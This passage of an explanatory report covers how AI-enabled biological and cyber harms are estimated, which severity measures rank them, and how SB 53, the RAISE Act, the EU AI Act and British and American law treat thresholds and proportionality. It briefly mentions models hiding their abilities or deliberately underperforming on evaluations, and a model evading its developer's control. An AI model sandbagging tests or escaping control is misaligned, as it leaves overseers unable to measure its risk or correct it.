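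Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one. That works if the experts picture only the attackers who have made it that far, which is hard to do 50 times in a row. The method also leaves out other connections, such as the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

In Righetti's model, raising both science graduates' laboratory success and the share who would try leads to far more deaths than raising either alone. If their success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share who would try rises, to one in a million, it gives fewer than 33,000. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000.

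A single mistake can also affect many factors at once. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model hides it, every factor that depends on the test scores will be too low. The simulation won't show this error because it is built on the assumption that the scores are correct. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other input if they added it to their models.

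### Missing scenarios and missing data

Any such estimate covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that have happened before, partly because a new kind of attack has no past rate to start from. Righetti leaves out states and larger organised groups. The results are not a safe minimum, however, because other omissions push the numbers up. The cyber models don't include improvements that defenders might make in response to AI, and they assume attackers can get past the AI companies' safeguards. Nobody has shown which set of omissions has the larger effect.

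Good data on losses would help with this conversion, but there is little of it. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and many companies keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Success rates for each stage of an attack are especially hard to find. There is no past case of a deliberate epidemic from which to estimate the damage.

SaferAI tested its reviewing process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch obvious mistakes, but the test involved only one reviewer. It also can't show that the other nine probabilities were right, since the expert and the researchers could share the same wrong belief.

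Predictions about real attacks would be a better check. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, there will be a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock and steal a company's files. Murray and colleagues think security firms should be able to see the change. Proving that AI caused it would still be difficult, because AI models and attackers' methods are both changing so quickly.

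### Is it a mistake to break the risk into parts?

Some safety researchers have a more basic objection to this approach. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that you can't make an AI system safe by examining its components separately. The system also includes its users, the organisations they work for and the technology around it, and danger can come from how all of these interact.

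For example, a company might give its security team an AI tool that finds flaws in software. The tool works well and reports hundreds of flaws a day. The team can't keep up, starts to skim the reports, and misses a flaw that an attacker later exploits. Testing each component separately would not have caught this failure, so multiplying the components' failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

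This is a good objection to using a benchmark score as a measure of safety. It has less force against SaferAI and Righetti, whose models already include real-world attackers, victims and obstacles. But their models only run from the attempt to the damage, which leaves out how people respond to each other. Defenders change their habits after an attack, and attackers then look for something else. Murray and colleagues accept part of this limit. They don't claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as job losses.

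Analysts can also combine the two approaches. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a technique from Leveson's school among the tools for finding scenarios, which analysts can then try to quantify. Analysts who look at the whole system first should miss fewer scenarios, but this won't supply the missing data. Few people have tried this on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports assessments of the wider system but notes that such audits are uncommon.

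Defenders of quantification reply that older industries had similar problems and still found the numbers useful. During the Apollo programme, engineers began using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and severity of each path to an accident. The nuclear, chemical and aviation industries later adopted it. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Nobody can observe an aircraft for that long, so engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts. Murray and colleagues stress that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to refine their methods and learned from failures.

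Estimates of AI risk will probably remain less reliable than nuclear ones for a long time. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and they have a blueprint that shows what it is connected to. AI developers have no such blueprint for a model's behaviour, and a model, unlike a valve, may respond to better safeguards by failing in new ways. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five supplement probabilities with firm requirements to rule out certain unacceptable events. Developers can't yet give guarantees of that kind for AI models.

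One sensible response is to make the estimates less precise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood and severity, so analysts only have to choose the right band. Comparisons can also be more reliable than totals. Righetti's figures with and without AI both depend on the same guess about how many people an epidemic would kill. If that guess is ten times too high, both totals are ten times too high, but the sevenfold increase stays the same.

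The evidence can't support much more precision than this. A regulator could use Righetti's report to distinguish a model that passed his thresholds from one that might lead to ten deaths a year, since the bottom of his range is 1,200, but not to decide whether the model that passed would lead to 8,000 deaths a year or 14,000.

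## Which measure of severity should be used?

No single measure works for every harm. A regulator should separately estimate deaths, financial losses, the number of people affected and how bad the worst cases could be. Otherwise, an engineered epidemic, a year of ransomware attacks or bad advice from a chatbot can each look like the most serious danger, depending on which measure the regulator chooses.

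### What each measure counts

Deaths are easy to define and compare. But a count of deaths leaves out injury, illness, fear and lost savings, so it understates dangers that ruin lives without ending them. It also gives the same weight to a death at 16 and a death at 90, and people disagree about whether it should. Governments may also leave some deaths out of the count. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the scores in Britain's register of national risks focus mainly on effects inside the country, even when the event happens abroad.

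Years of healthy life lost are a broader measure. Analysts add the years people lose by dying early to a fraction of the years they spend ill, using a larger fraction for worse illnesses. Someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses 60 years, and ten years with an illness weighted at 0.2 count as two lost years. The measure includes injury and mental illness, and it gives more weight to harms that fall on the young, such as teenage suicide. Critics usually object that it treats saving an old or disabled person as less valuable than saving a young or healthy one. It also doesn't count theft or lost privacy.

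Money can measure theft, damage and lost work, and it is the natural unit for comparing a harm with the cost of a rule. But it gives more weight to harms to people and companies with a lot to lose. A loss of $50,000 could ruin a family and would barely affect a bank, but it counts the same in both cases.

The number of people affected shows how widely a harm spreads. By this measure, the data breaches that Japanese businesses reported in 2026 look enormous because they affected 260 million people (some counted more than once), though they may not have killed anyone. A person whose email address leaked counts as much as a person who lost their savings, so the measure gives too much weight to minor harms from widely used products.

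Irreversibility matters because people can't correct a mistake they can't undo. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the factors developers must consider. But irreversibility doesn't measure the size of a harm. Deleting a photo album and wiping out a species are both permanent, so a regulator still needs another measure.

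Violations of rights include harms that hardly appear in the other measures. If a hiring tool rejects 10,000 applicants because of their ethnicity, nobody dies and no property is damaged. Size is again hard to measure, because one unlawful rejection violates the same right as 10,000. People also disagree about what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, so a single severity label can hide whose judgement it reflects.

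### Putting a price on deaths

Governments use the value of a statistical life to add deaths to financial losses. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $8.75 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $8.75 million, the figure Righetti used for deaths in an epidemic. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

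The figure describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. It may not suit catastrophes. Valuing 2.5 million deaths at $8.75 million each gives about $22 trillion, but that total leaves out what a society loses when so many people die at once that hospitals and food supplies fail.

The value also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. A regulator who used a separate value for each country would treat an attack on a poor country as less severe than the same attack on a rich one. Using one value for everybody avoids this, though somebody still has to choose that value.

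### How the ranking changes

Suppose a regulator is comparing three dangers, with invented figures:

- An engineered epidemic has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year. It would infect 200 million people, kill 2 million and cost $10 trillion. Most of the dead would be old, and would lose 15 healthy years on average.
- Ransomware attacks cost businesses $3 billion a year, disrupt services for a million people and cause five deaths in hospitals.
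- A popular chatbot gives poor mental-health advice to five million people a year. This contributes to 40 suicides among young people and adds $50 million to the cost of treatment.

| Measure | Epidemic | Ransomware | Chatbot | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 5 | 40 | Epidemic |
| Healthy years lost to early death, per year | 1,500 | 200 | 2,400 | Chatbot |
| Expected financial loss per year | $500 million | $3 billion | $50 million | Ransomware |
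| Expected number of people affected per year | 10,000 | 1 million | 5 million | Chatbot |
| Deaths in a typical year | 0 | 5 | 40 | Chatbot |
| Deaths in the worst single event | 2 million | 30 | 1 | Epidemic |

Converting all harms to dollars produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the dollar value assigned to each death. Ransomware ranks first at $8.75 million per death, but the epidemic ranks first if the value is above about $26 million.

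### Severity scores from 1 to 5

Many organisations instead score severity from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes one such scale, which runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". These scales are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without showing how much worse one is than another.

The severity levels in the British register are far apart. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that in earlier editions a "minor" cyberattack was one that cost tens of millions of pounds, while a "catastrophic" one cost tens of billions and killed more than 1,000 people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

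This is why averaging the scores can understate the average cost. Suppose one event costs £50 million and scores 1, and another costs £50 billion and scores 5. Their average score is 3, which stands for hundreds of millions of pounds, but their average cost is about £25 billion.

The UK Government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* scored each emergency from 0 to 5 for deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, then averaged the scores. An event with the maximum score for deaths and zero for everything else would have averaged 1, the same as an event that scored 1 on all five. The 2026 register bases the score on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions. That is an improvement, although an event that is catastrophic in one dimension can now score the same as one that is catastrophic in all seven.

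Multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score causes a similar problem. The British register also scores likelihood from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance below 0.2% and 3 means a chance of 1% to 5%. An event with a 3% chance of costing £500 million would score 3 × 3 = 9, with an expected cost of £15 million. An event with a 0.1% chance of costing £50 billion would score only 1 × 5 = 5, despite an expected cost of £50 million. The register sensibly plots the two scores on a grid instead of multiplying them.

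Analysts can fix a severity scale by weighting each level according to how serious it is. In its test of how chatbots respond to teenagers, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* used expert judgement to convert a clinical scale of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as level 1, instead of three times as much under the raw scores. The weights are debatable, but other people can see and challenge them.

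### The thresholds in use

California's SB 53 is one of the first laws to define a catastrophe caused by AI. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

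- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The second item might exclude a $5 billion AI-assisted attack because humans were overseeing it. In the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026, people usually chose the targets and supervised the work.

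SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, so it applies a version of marginal risk. The other source can't be another foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions from its model because a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California and adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version, which set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New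 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI uses two thresholds for severe harm. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This paraphrases California's threshold but omits the serious injuries that California counts, though OpenAI presents it as one example of severe harm rather than a full definition.

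The European Union counts much smaller harms. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, treats a single death as a "serious incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. It sets no numerical threshold for "systemic risk", the term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers significant effects on the European market that can spread at scale, whether because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

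| Threshold | People | Money or property | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | None |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| EU, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property | Serious harm to the environment, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
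| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Significant effects on rights or society |
| UK register, "catastrophic" (earlier edition) | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Five further dimensions in the 2026 edition, including security and the environment |

Each threshold that pairs a number of people with a sum of money implies a dollar value per person. SB 53 implies $20 million per person killed or seriously injured ($1 billion divided by 50 people). An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The drafters doubled the implied value of a person, probably without meaning to, when they halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure. OpenAI's threshold implies roughly $100 million per person. In the earlier example, the epidemic would rank first using OpenAI's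 value, while ransomware would rank first using SB 53's.

These thresholds are also easy to confuse with expected harm. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is based on how bad a harm would be if it happened. Righetti suggests that a model that added 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, would meet it, but his figure is already discounted for the low probability of an epidemic. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people adds only 1,000 expected deaths, but the epidemic would still be far over OpenAI's threshold.

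### What a single-incident threshold leaves out

A threshold for single incidents leaves out harm that builds up from many small ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* starts from a figure of 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice. It estimates that each month ChatGPT replies with too little empathy or understanding in about 100,000 conversations with teenagers about self-harm without suicidal intent. Like the paper's comparison of chatbots, this estimate doesn't count people hurt.

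Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of those replies contributed to a death. That would be about 120 deaths a year, more than twice SB 53's threshold. But they would happen separately, so no single incident would come close to it. Even if the deaths happened together, they would fall outside the definition, because bad advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct California lists. In Europe, just one of these deaths could count as a serious incident.

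The same problem arises with money. If a criminal uses an AI agent to take $200,000 from each of 10,000 small companies, the total is $2 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so it isn't clear whether the thefts count as one catastrophe or 10,000 ordinary crimes.

Slow changes are even harder to count. OpenAI's legal framework lists harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, as a systemic risk. But the company currently estimates severity and probability only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The British government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it assesses with a different method from the 1-to-5 scale.

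The narrow threshold can reasonably be defended, but only for laws about catastrophes. Consumer protection and negligence law already deal with many small harms, and the RAISE Act states that its duties add to those in other laws. Courts are much worse at dealing with a catastrophe, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for it. A regulator who used the same threshold to decide which AI harms matter in general would miss the chatbot entirely.

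### A copyright example

Even after choosing a unit, analysts have to decide which number to report in that unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* shows why this matters when it estimates how much a company might pay each year because its chatbot reproduces copyrighted text:

1. A medium-sized service has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, which makes 3.65 million queries a year.
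2. About 1% of queries, or 36,500, try to get around the model's safeguards.
3. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, fails on 0.6% of these, which gives 219 failures.
4. About 0.2% of the failures lead to a paid claim, which gives 0.44 claims a year.
5. A typical court award is $31,591, so the yearly cost is about $14,000.

The paper rounds each number to a power of ten and gets about $10,000. The calculation is an illustration, and some of the inputs are weak. The 1% covers attempts to get around safeguards on any subject, and most of those attempts have nothing to do with copyright. The 0.2% is the number of federal copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, but many lawsuits end without an award.

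The more serious problem is in the last step. The $31,591 is the middle of 202 American awards on a logarithmic scale, so about half of awards should be smaller. Expected harm requires the average award, which is much higher. The paper gives a spread from $345 to $2.9 million for two standard deviations on either side. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the average is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $31,591 × 12.8 ≈ $400,000

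Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the awards, about 2.26. The expected loss is therefore 0.44 × $400,000, or nearly $180,000 a year. This is about 13 times the first estimate. Halving the model's failure rate would change the result much less than switching between the two kinds of average does.

Awards with this spread have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme ones account for most of the total. About one award in 44 would exceed $2.9 million, but these awards would make up 60% of the money. The exact share is uncertain, because a sample of 202 would contain only four or five awards that large.

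A company could easily miss this in its own records. In ten years it would face about four claims, and there is only about a 10% chance that any would exceed $2.9 million. Its accountants would probably see a decade of modest payments and conclude that the risk was small. Deaths from epidemics and losses from cyberattacks probably have heavy tails too, so we can learn little about the expected harm from a few quiet years after a model's release.

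### Expected harm or the worst cases?

The copyright example can also show how expected harm differs from measures of the worst cases. All the figures below describe the same risk:

| Measure | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Typical (median) year | $0 |
| Expected loss | $180,000 |
| Loss exceeded in one year out of 100 | About $3 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $11 million |

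Financial analysts call the third figure the value at risk and the fourth the expected shortfall. Value at risk marks where the worst years begin, but it doesn't show how bad they get. Two companies could both have a value at risk of $3 million even if one would lose $4 million in its worst years and the other $400 million. Expected shortfall distinguishes them, but analysts need to know the shape of the tail to calculate it, and the tail usually contains very little data.

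The case for expected harm is that it gives every death the same weight, whether people die together or one at a time. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another reliably kills ten people a year. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would deal with the first, although the second kills ten times as many people on average. Expected harms are also easy to add up across dangers and to compare with costs.

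The argument for looking at the worst cases is that losses average out only for those who survive them. A company with $1 million in the bank can afford an expected loss of $180,000 a year, but a $3 million award would bankrupt it, and later good years couldn't make up the loss. Similarly, a health system might cope with 100,000 extra deaths spread over a century but collapse if they all came in one month. Expected harm should include some of the extra damage from such a collapse, but analysts who multiply deaths by a fixed price will leave it out.

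A weakness of worst-case measures is that someone can always imagine a worse case. The British register therefore uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, the excluded extremes may contain much of the expected harm. In the copyright example, ignoring the largest 1% of awards would remove almost half of the expected loss.

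Expected harm is the better guide for frequent harms that people can recover from, such as most fraud and bad advice. For a danger that could do irreparable damage in one event, regulators should also set a limit on the chance of that event, even if the expected harm looks tolerable. How strict the limit should be depends partly on how much worse it is to lose many people at once than to lose the same number over time. Better tests can't settle that question, so legislators should answer it openly when they set the limit.

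## What does the law mean by a proportionate measure?

In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. British safety law and American administrative law use different tests, so the same rule may be required in one legal system, allowed but not required in another, and hard to defend in a third.

### The three steps in EU law

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim and does so consistently. Suppose a regulator banned one downloadable model to keep criminals from getting help with hacking, but left an equally capable model on the market. Criminals would switch to the second model, so the ban would probably not be suitable.

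A measure is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. A ban therefore fails this test if identity checks would stop as many attackers, but passes if they would stop only 90% as many, even if the checks are far less burdensome. The regulator chooses the level of protection, and necessity depends only on whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it.

The last step is to check whether the burden clearly outweighs the benefit. A ban that deprived hospitals of a good diagnostic tool to prevent a few scam emails would fail, even if nothing milder could stop the emails.

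The EU's treaties require lawmakers to explain why a draft law is proportionate and to keep its burdens in proportion to its aim. A company that challenges an EU measure in court usually has to show that the measure is clearly inappropriate, but the institution that adopted it must be able to show what it took into account. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a cotton subsidy scheme because the Council had left out some labour costs when judging whether farmers could still grow cotton at a profit.

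Courts give regulators wide discretion in technical matters. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* cites three judgments on this. The oldest, from 1991, was about a Munich university that wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty. The court accepted that the European Commission needs discretion when it makes complex technical evaluations, but said that it must in return examine the facts carefully and impartially, hear the people affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission lost, partly because its expert group lacked the right expertise.

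In the other two cases, *Gauweiler* (2015) and *Weiss* (2018), the court upheld European Central Bank bond-buying programmes. Germany's constitutional court refused to follow *Weiss* in 2020, objecting that the Court of Justice had hardly weighed the programme's economic side effects. Senior judges therefore disagree about how closely courts should examine the last step. An AI developer would probably be more likely to win by showing that the regulator ignored relevant evidence than by arguing that it drew the wrong conclusion from a cyber test.

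### How much testing can a regulator demand?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026, applies the three steps to this requirement. Its lead authors work at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, but they wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

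They treat an evaluation as suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, and they propose four criteria for judging this:

- **Realistic:** it reflects the conditions of real use.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- **Specific:** it measures something that matters for the particular risk, such as a step in an attack.
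- **Rigorous:** it follows good measurement practice, so that its results are valid and reliable.

Many of the tests described earlier would do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, the biology benchmarks on which every leading model now scores highly are specific but no longer sensitive. The paper sets no pass mark and leaves regulators to decide case by case how well an evaluation must meet each criterion.

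The necessity step compares evaluations with each other. An evaluation is necessary if no other is both at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model or interruptions to a service. This is an odd sense of "necessary", because several evaluations of the same risk can all be necessary if the more informative ones are also more burdensome.

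The paper's example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available code. It compares three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit artificial flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
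| BountyBench | Complete a range of attack tasks in conditions closer to an expert's work | Higher, since testers must set up several systems | Shows where in an attack the model fails |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest | Gives the most realistic and statistically reliable result |

All three benchmarks pass the necessity step because each provides something the others can't provide as cheaply. A fourth benchmark that cost as much as CyberGym and revealed less than BountyBench would fail this step.

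The regulator then has to choose among the three by weighing the information each provides against the burden it imposes. The paper suggests starting with cheap evaluations and requiring more expensive ones only if the results are unclear, the model scores near the maximum, or there are other signs of high risk. A developer might run HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if the model scored well. The regulator should also consider the developer's size and how it plans to release the model.

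This is a sensible way to spare developers of weak models from expensive tests. It depends on the cheap evaluation being fair, since a model can fail because of poor scaffolding or because it is deliberately underperforming. Pointing the model to the flawed code reduces the scaffolding problem but does not prevent deliberate underperformance. The approach will probably save leading developers little, because a model that can break into a hardened network is unlikely to fail the cheap evaluation.

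The paper's larger limit is that it considers only the burden of testing. An evaluation might cost $200,000 and lead a regulator to block a product worth billions. Even if the evaluation was proportionate, blocking the product might not be. That depends on the expected harm and the milder options available, and no benchmark measures those.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle allows EU authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists can say how large it is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) remains a standard account of the principle. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities must identify a potentially harmful effect, evaluate the available data, and establish how uncertain the science is before they use the principle.

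A worrying test result could help meet all three. For example, a trial might show that a model helps people plan how to build a virus, without showing how many would try or succeed. The principle fits biological risks like this better than purely financial cyber risks, because the Commission wrote its guidelines mainly for health and the environment.

Precautionary measures must still be proportionate. The European Commission says that they must not aim at zero risk, and that authorities should consider milder options, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. The measures should also be similar in scope to those in comparable areas where the data are complete. A regulator who restricts an AI model for giving laboratory advice should therefore be able to explain why a textbook with the same advice is treated differently. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate but can also be the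 only possible response.

Authorities also have to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing. This comparison covers more than economic effects, and the Commission says public health should carry more weight than economic considerations. So an EU regulator may lawfully choose a health measure that costs more than the harm it prevents, as long as the difference isn't clearly excessive.

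The precautionary principle doesn't generally require a company to prove its product safe, though people sometimes read it that way. EU law requires such proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. For other products, the Commission allows authorities to shift the burden of proof to the producer in particular cases, but not as a general rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts don't think the principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Legislators could still require approval for AI models, but they would have to justify that choice on its own merits.

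For evaluations, precaution is mostly a reason to test more. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* gives considerable weight to testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. An expensive evaluation is therefore easier to justify when cheaper ones have left a serious danger unresolved.

### Is the AI Act itself proportionate?

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it is meant to impose stricter rules where the risk is higher. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires some other systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, and leaves most of the rest alone.

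Some legal scholars argue that the Act doesn't really follow this approach. Their first complaint is that it hardly considers benefits. Suppose an AI system detects cancer more accurately than any other, but nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. EU rules on medical devices allow a manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the risk. The AI Act also applies to such devices, but it is unclear whether it allows the same argument.

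The critics also say that the evidence behind the categories is thin. When the Commission proposed the law, it acknowledged that robust data on AI harms were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. It never properly explained how it had chosen the list of high-risk uses. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though a smaller model can be just as dangerous. Critics regard this threshold as a political compromise.

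A third objection is that the categories are fixed in advance. A simple tool that finds duplicate records can fall into the high-risk category because of the sector it is used in, and its developer then has to document why it should be exempt. A health app that gives bad advice may escape most requirements because it doesn't legally count as a medical device.

These are fair criticisms, but fixed categories have some advantages. Companies know in advance which rules apply, and regulators don't have to assess thousands of products one by one. The Act also lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses, and requires it to consider benefits when it adds a use.

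Other scholars read the Act more generously. For high-risk systems, it requires "appropriate" measures that take account of the state of the art, and it allows acceptable risks to remain. They think this wording could accommodate a principle from safety engineering, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, a developer could stop adding safeguards once the next one would cost far too much for the protection it gave.

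The Act's text doesn't fully support this reading. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design out risks as far as "technically feasible", and many safeguards are technically feasible but extremely expensive. This wording also applies to high-risk systems rather than to general-purpose models as such, so it doesn't settle how much the developer of a leading model must spend on preventing an epidemic or a cyberattack.

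### The British rule of gross disproportion

ALARP comes from British safety law. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

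The rule deliberately favours safety, since a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross. Its nuclear inspectors started from rules of thumb under which costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a possible explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion is so unlikely that the expected benefit of preventing it is only £9,283, but the company might still have to spend about £93,000.

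The British rule places a duty directly on companies, while the EU test limits what EU institutions can impose. If several measures have acceptable costs under the British rule, HSE expects the company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, and it won't accept a less protective one because it is much cheaper. HSE also ignores a company's ability to pay, whereas the AI Office researchers would take a developer's size into account. HSE's approach prevents a small company from using a lack of money to justify selling a more dangerous product, but it could also push small developers out of the market.

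In practice, inspectors rarely do a cost-benefit calculation. They usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice, and a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Good practice for AI models is still changing quickly, so a regulator who adopted the British rule would have to rely more on the calculation, and therefore on uncertain estimates of harm.

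British nuclear regulation shows how the rule can go wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes three levels of risk. Some risks are unacceptable, others are tolerable if a company has made them as low as reasonably practicable, and the smallest are "broadly acceptable", so regulators don't push companies to reduce them further. Regulators treat a one in a million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, and they convert that risk into a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times that dose, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

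Inspectors were supposed to use the dose to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but the taskforce found that companies and regulators both treat it as a target. In another case, an inspector questioned where a proven reactor design stored its used fuel, and one proposed alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after a lot of delay and expense. A threshold for AI risk could also become a target if developers found it safer to meet every number than to argue about whether it made sense.

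Some lawyers want to drop the word "gross". In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the requirement an "unjustified gloss" on the law. The law firm Burges Salmon proposed asking whether a measure is proportionate in light of several factors, and says the taskforce recommended essentially the same test. Ministers instead promised, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The wider reform is behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some key clarifications, including of risk definitions, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

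### Costs and reasons in American law

The United States has no general requirement that laws be proportionate. If Congress passes an economic regulation that doesn't affect a specially protected right, such as free speech, courts ask only whether it has a rational basis. Congress could therefore impose a very expensive rule on AI developers without showing that a cheaper one would fail.

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directed federal agencies to adopt a rule only if they had good reason to think that its benefits justified its costs. A White House office reviews the most important rules before they take effect. Companies can't sue to enforce the order, and it doesn't apply to state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

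Companies can ask a court to strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency then has to show that it looked at the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation for its choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court used this standard to reject a decision to deregulate. The government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it had come to doubt that the seat belts would work, and the court said the government hadn't explained why it didn't just require airbags.

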